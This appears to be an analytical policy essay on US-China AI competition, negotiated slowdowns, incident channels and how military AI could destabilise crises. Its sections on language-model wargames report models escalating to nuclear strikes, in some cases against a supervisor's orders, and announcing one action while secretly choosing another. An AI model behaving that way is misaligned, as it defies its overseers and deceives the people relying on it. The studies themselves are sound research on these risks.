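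| Negotiated pace | A will give up some advantage for safety, or wants to freeze its lead | That neither side runs larger projects than agreed |

**Racing for dominance** is attractive because it doesn't depend on trusting anyone, but its weakness is the message it sends to rivals. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that on 20 November President Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China and said at the same press conference that "whoever wins SI wins". (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.) A Chinese planner who takes the second remark seriously has to treat second place as defeat, which is an enmity close to 1. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States could preserve a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. That would give China less reason to panic, provided China could tell that the United States wasn't racing to superintelligence.

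In 2024 Amodei proposed a coalition, which he called an "entente strategy", with military superiority as the stick and the benefits of AI as the carrot. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently on top. This could sound like an invitation to an Indian or Brazilian government, but Katzke and Futerman think such language gives China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

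Sharing benefits could still make the race safer. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 faces an 80 per cent risk of disaster if enmity is 1. If each side came to regard the other's victory as worth 60 per cent of its own, enmity would fall to 0.4, the leader could raise its care to 0.5, and the risk would fall to 50 per cent. But B has to believe the benefits will continue once A no longer needs its cooperation. A could make the promise more credible by delivering medicines, electricity or computing power now, in instalments, so that B loses little by cooperating for another year.

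Penalties also make a forerunner's offers harder for its rivals to believe. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign ministry responded in December by warning against a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). The restrictions had reportedly slowed some Chinese models, so they may have worked as a penalty, but they have also given Alibaba and DeepSeek more reason to train their next models on Chinese chips.

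**A negotiated pace** sends the most reassuring signal, because a state bent on dominance would be very reluctant to give up time. It also needs the most verification. Suppose A is seven months ahead of B and both agree to work at half speed. The capability gap stays the same, but B now needs 14 months to cover it, so A gains time to test its systems. If B cheats and keeps working at full speed, it catches up after 14 months. If inspectors catch B after four months, A will have lost only two months of its lead.

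Slow inspections are riskier for B than for A, because B starts behind. If A cheated for four months, the gap would grow from seven months to nine, perhaps just when a new model mattered most. B may also see an equal slowdown as a way to keep it permanently in second place. It would probably ask for something in return for agreeing, such as access to chips.

### The argument over slowing down

Amodei changed his emphasis in an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI ..." (quoted in MeriTalk). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already urged Trump and Xi to negotiate an international pause, introduced a bill on 23 September to pause advanced AI development until safeguards were in place.

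The Pentagon's Cameron Stanley replied the same day that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Trump had already rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up.

The phrase is unfair to Amodei in one respect, because his essay also asked for coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. But American companies could slow down long before China agreed to anything, so Stanley's worry is reasonable. If A worked at half speed for a year while B kept its pace, A would make six months' progress and B twelve, and a seven-month lead would shrink to one month.

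That is probably too pessimistic, since Chinese laboratories learn partly from American models. If having fewer new models to learn from slowed them to three-quarters of their old speed, they would make nine months' progress in a year, and A would still be four months ahead. Unlike disarmament, slowing down would also let A keep every model it already had. A could speed up again if B got too close, though restarting a large project takes time.

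A short American slowdown could sacrifice little or be reckless, depending on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which nobody knows. Stanley's argument is strongest against a long slowdown with no inspections, but it is weak against an offer to slow down only if China does, because the United States would be no worse off if China refused.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

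The two governments had begun to talk about AI by then. On 20 September, in New York, Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Both governments left chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue, held as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

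Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The next round was due in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

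Whether the November round took place is unclear. The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November, and an opinion piece three days earlier, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the meeting as due that month. Neither government appears to have confirmed by early December that officials had met. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but their conversation could not replace a meeting where specialists compare how they test models.

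An incident channel could be useful even between rivals who trust each other little. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, Chinese officials would see an American attack. A prompt American warning could persuade them that it was an accident, but a government that had ordered the attack could send the same warning. The channel would work better if both sides agreed in advance what to report and what evidence to include. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the two sides had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

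The Shenzhen meeting produced a bolder promise. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in AI's military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)), but the account mentions no specific limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which is narrower but much easier to define.

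TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A commander might approve a whole operation once, approve every strike separately, or click "approve" 500 times an hour without reading anything. An outsider couldn't tell which, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update. On 30 September, less than a week after Xi's visit, Trump's government gave China a reason for doubt when Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

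Rules about ships are much easier to check, because a captain can see how close the other ship came. Chinese and American officers met in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

Six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These audits may soon provide a small part of what verification would require, but Beijing would have little reason to trust an American auditor's report unless Chinese experts could check it. To allow that, the American government would have to let them see how its companies' best models work.

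## How military AI could start or widen a war in a crisis

Two governments that both want peace could still end up at war after a collision at sea or a false alarm. *Crisis stability* is how little either side in a crisis would gain by striking first. It depends on fear of an attack within hours or days, whereas preventive war comes from fear that a rival will be stronger in a few years.

Suppose state A loses nothing if the crisis ends peacefully, 30 if it strikes first, and 50 if state B strikes first. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that B is about to attack, its average loss from waiting is 20, so it waits. If faster and more accurate weapons raise A's loss from a first strike by B to 90, its average loss from waiting rises to 36, so A strikes even though it thinks B is no more likely to attack than before. B can work this out too, which gives it more reason to expect an attack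 and to strike first itself.

Military AI could make crises more dangerous in four ways. A forerunner has some control over each, because they depend on different applications.

| What could start or widen a war | Applications that contribute most | What A can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Less time to decide | Missile-warning software, fast targeting, automatic responses to cyberattacks | Whether to use the time AI saves for checking or for striking sooner |
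| Machine error or unexpected interaction | Armed drones and underwater vehicles that operate close to B's | Where to send them and when they may fire |
| Lower human cost of using force | Uncrewed aircraft and ships | How often to use them and whether to arm them |
| False confidence in a quick victory | Planning software, targeting software, secret cyber weapons | Who tests the claims and who hears about the failures |

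### Less time to decide

In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers had nearly two weeks to decide what to do about Soviet missiles in Cuba. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) puts the recordings of their meetings at 43 hours. Several advisers first wanted to bomb the missiles but came to prefer a naval blockade.

AI can shorten the time a state's leaders have to decide, even if that state doesn't use AI itself. If state A's software can find state B's launchers and direct aircraft to them within minutes, B's leaders have to assume their weapons will be destroyed if they deliberate for long. They may let junior officers fire, or launch at the first warning.

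Warnings of attack are often wrong. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

A few extra minutes can make it much clearer whether an attack is real. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that A will attack on a given night of a crisis. B's warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet nights. When the alarm sounds, there is only about a 9 per cent chance that A is attacking. If B has time to check a separate, equally accurate radar, that chance rises to 91 per cent when the radar also detects an attack and falls to 0.1 per cent when it doesn't.

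AI could help B make that check. Software that reads the radar data in one minute instead of ten gives B's leaders nine more minutes to think. AI could also give earlier warning by detecting preparations in satellite images that analysts haven't had time to study. Kennedy had his two weeks because a spy plane photographed the Cuban sites before the missiles were ready.

Faster software can make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on how a military uses the time it saves. Checking one program's output with another doesn't help if both learned from the same data and make the same mistakes. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related worry, that defence planners will rely on brittle recommendations they can't inspect.

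### Machines that react to machines

A 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, separates *accidental* escalation from *inadvertent* escalation. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended it, as when a drone fires because of a software fault. It is inadvertent when one side does something on purpose without realising that the other will see it as escalation, as when B mistakes a routine patrol for the start of an attack.

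Automated weapons have already killed people by misidentifying aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which can fire largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. This did not lead to war because the victims were on the same side, but a similar mistake over the Taiwan Strait could kill Chinese pilots and start one.

Two programs can also cause trouble when both work as intended. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs pushed the price of a biology book about flies above $23 million. One program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other set its price just below the first's. Each rule was sensible enough by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent in every round.

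Armed drones could do something similar. Suppose A's drones respond to an approach by sending 20 per cent more aircraft than B has sent, while B's respond with 10 per cent fewer than A has. Each exchange multiplies the numbers by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so they double every nine exchanges. Commanders would have more than a week to notice before the numbers doubled if there were one exchange a day, but only a minute and a half if there were one every ten seconds. The term "flash war" refers to escalation at this kind of speed.

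Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"?*, point out that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine decide to start a war. Their examples are encounters between autonomous aircraft or underwater vehicles and automatic responses to cyberattacks. The cyber example seems more dangerous because the defender may not know who attacked it and could retaliate against the wrong country.

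Military AI also makes deterrence harder to practise. According to a RAND summary reprinted by DefenceTalk as *Future of war deterrence in the age of thinking machines*, deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people, but now involves several other kinds of understanding. For example, a captain who turns his ship away to calm a confrontation needs the other side's software to recognise the gesture. After a wargame with autonomous systems, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues recommended in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) assessing how likely new weapons and ways of using them are to escalate a conflict, and wargaming more scenarios.

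A can reduce the danger without giving up autonomous weapons. If a person has to approve each increase and takes an hour to do it, the number of drones in the example doubles in nine hours instead of 90 seconds. Stock exchanges impose a similar delay when they halt trading for a few minutes because prices are falling too fast. Rules for encounters at sea, like the ones Chinese and American officers reviewed in Shanghai, could also keep uncrewed vessels a minimum distance apart.

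### Losing a drone

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed to bomb the launch site if this happened, but he decided to wait. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory attack and then called it off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) credits the absence of a pilot with keeping the incident from becoming a war.

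That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran, bombed it, and about a week later killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Relations had worsened in the meantime, so the contractor's death was only part of the reason for the difference.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, tested the idea with wargames in which groups of national security professionals faced the same crisis. The only difference, he explained in *War on the Rocks*, was that he told some groups the enemy had shot down a drone and the others that it had shot down a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone escalated less. He also checked the result with a survey experiment, described in *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022).

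Because the game changed only one fact, it is much better evidence than a comparison of 2019 with 1962. Its main limitation is who the players were. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react to a shootdown in the same way. A government that had told its public the drone was a symbol of national pride might find it harder to hold back.

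Drones also let a government put off risking its own people. It can watch a disputed island with uncrewed aircraft and keep its pilots at home, which gives both sides time to talk. A drone can also hold its fire when a frightened pilot might shoot in self-defence.

The drawback is that governments use drones more readily. MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that states are more willing to send uncrewed systems into a dispute and less likely to retaliate when they lose one. Whether the total risk rises or falls depends on how much more often states deploy drones and how much less often they retaliate.

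Suppose country A flies 10 crewed patrols a year near country B, B shoots down 5 per cent of them, and each loss has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a serious clash. A can expect 0.05 clashes a year. If A switches to drones and the chance per loss falls to 2 per cent, the expected number falls to 0.01. But if drones are so cheap and safe for A that it flies 100 patrols, the number rises to 0.1, twice as many as with pilots. Drones reduce the expected number of clashes here only if A flies fewer than 50 patrols, and that limit would be lower if B were more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft.

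Lin-Greenberg's result applies to the loss of a drone, not to the harm a drone does. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The lack of a pilot did not stop the United States from striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. An unarmed surveillance drone is therefore much more likely to calm a crisis than an armed one.

Sending drones can also fail to show that a government is serious, because no crew is at risk. Military Times reports that some of Lin-Greenberg's players preferred a crewed B-2 bomber to an uncrewed equivalent because it put American lives at risk, and that many teams wanted to send both.

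### Language models in charge of invented countries

Payne writes that no one proposes that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, should make nuclear decisions. They may still advise the people who do. Erskine and Miller worry about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust and follow what a computer recommends. They think fluent language makes it worse because people mistake an imitation of judgement for real judgement.

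The early experiments used models that are now obsolete. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of one model govern eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

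All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and all built up their forces. In the peaceful scenario, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of GPT-3.5's actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 per cent of its actions. The finding of initial escalation depends partly on the scoring, in which one act of military posturing cancelled out two peaceful gestures. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 with 12 later models, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

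*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a war game. The 214 experts, in 48 teams, advised the American president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by simulating whole teams, 80 times for each version of the set-up.

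GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the newer models were less like the experts, at least by this measure. The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with one another, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as strict pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. If such different descriptions don't significantly change a model's choices, the model is not much use for predicting what a particular foreign leader will do.

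### Newer models and nuclear weapons

Payne's 2026 experiment used more capable models and a longer game. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose.

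| Share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86 per cent | 79 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Went as far as threatening a strategic nuclear attack | 64 per cent | 29 per cent | 36 per cent |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 7 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Won against other models without a deadline | 100 per cent | 25 per cent | 0 |
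| Won against other models with a deadline | 33 per cent | 38 per cent | 75 per cent |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most under a deadline. In open-ended games it was so restrained that its opponents took advantage of it, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had a deadline. A military that had tested it only in open-ended scenarios would have got a very misleading idea of how it behaves.

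The figures for all-out war include accidents, and only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only the affected side. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other.

After one side made a nuclear threat or used a nuclear weapon, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing badly.

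The game itself may explain some of this aggression. It rewarded territory, and in at least one scenario the player read that its opportunity might not come again. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story. Twenty-one games are also a small sample.

A much larger test gives a different impression, because the models rarely recommended using nuclear weapons. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, again including GPT-5.2, about 151 situations written by experts. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per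 cent of answers depending on the model.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Payne measured the share of games that included nuclear use, while Jensen and colleagues measured the share of individual answers that chose it. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players each making one choice per turn. If every choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one, still far below the 95 per cent in which Payne saw tactical nuclear use. An opponent who keeps escalating, a deadline and a prize for winning probably explain much of the remaining gap.

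For a military that wants advice from AI, inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be very different.

### What a game can reveal about a president

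Simulations are most useful for comparisons. If players escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a pilot, and everything else is the same, the absence of a pilot is probably the reason. Simulations are much worse at estimating how likely a real leader is to go to war. Experts in a wargame know that nobody will die, and a language model has no family who could be killed. Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack anything like it.

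Not all researchers who use models this way claim that the models behave like human leaders or states. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for instance, says that showing this is not its main aim. Newer models' advice does at least vary with the country they are advising. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, they recommended nuclear threats or strikes in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. In a smaller sample, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. These differences could reflect real differences in policy or just what people have written about those countries, and there is no way to tell which without experts' answers to the same questions.

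### False confidence in a quick victory

Rivals may fight, as Russia and Japan did in 1904, because they disagree about who would win. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and war would leave each of them 10 worse off. A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 70. B thinks its own chance is 60 per cent, so it won't accept less than 50. Together they want at least 120, so no settlement can satisfy both. If they agreed that A's chance was 65 per cent, A would accept 55 and B 25, which would leave 20 to bargain over.

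AI could prevent such wars by giving both sides a more accurate picture of each other's forces. This is the best reason to think better intelligence makes crises safer. But it works only if both sides have a similar picture, and some AI weapons depend on secrecy. If A's confidence comes from a hidden way into B's air-defence network, A, like Japan in 1904, can't prove its strength without revealing the secret. Large numbers of drones are less of a problem, since A can show them to B.

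The 2006 Lebanon war is an example of what happens when leaders expect technology to win quickly. On 12 July, the militant group Hezbollah crossed into Israel, captured two soldiers and killed others. Israel's cabinet approved a major attack within hours. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was a former fighter pilot who expected to win mainly through air power. On the first night, aircraft destroyed many of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket launchers in about half an hour, and Halutz reportedly told the prime minister that Israel had won the war.

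In the 2006 Lebanon war, Israel had excellent intelligence and its bombs hit their targets. But Hezbollah had thousands of short-range rockets, which were cheap and easy to hide, and it fired about 4,000 in 34 days. Israel sent in ground troops and ended the war without a clear victory. An official inquiry, the Winograd Commission, found that the government had chosen an immediate, intensive attack without a detailed plan.

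Israel would probably have retaliated for the raid anyway, but its confidence in air power made a large war look like a short operation. AI could encourage the same mistake, as it may have done in the war with Iran.

Weisiger argues that pursuing military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe its effects will be more immediate than politics and past wars suggest. He expects nuclear weapons to keep deterring attacks on a great power's most important interests. He also thinks advanced AI could make a well-supplied defensive position even harder to attack. A leader who agreed with him would see little hope of a quick victory.

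The Lebanon example supports his claim, because the weapons worked and the leaders' expectations were the problem. But "only" is too strong. Petrov's false alarm didn't depend on anyone exaggerating what the satellites could do, and two groups of drones could start shooting even if neither government overestimated AI. A RAND study for the US Air Force was more cautious, finding that a single technology usually helps deterrence to fail without being the main cause, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen familiar problems.

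Correcting exaggerated beliefs may be harder than Weisiger implies. In the Taiwan wargame, Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the new autonomous weapon was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, but this had no statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it suggests that telling decision-makers a weapon's error rate isn't enough. A could instead have them play a wargame in which the weapon fails, before they have to decide about a real war.

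Exaggerated claims by A's government and companies can also frighten B. These claims may help deter B in calm times, but in a crisis they give B a reason to strike first.
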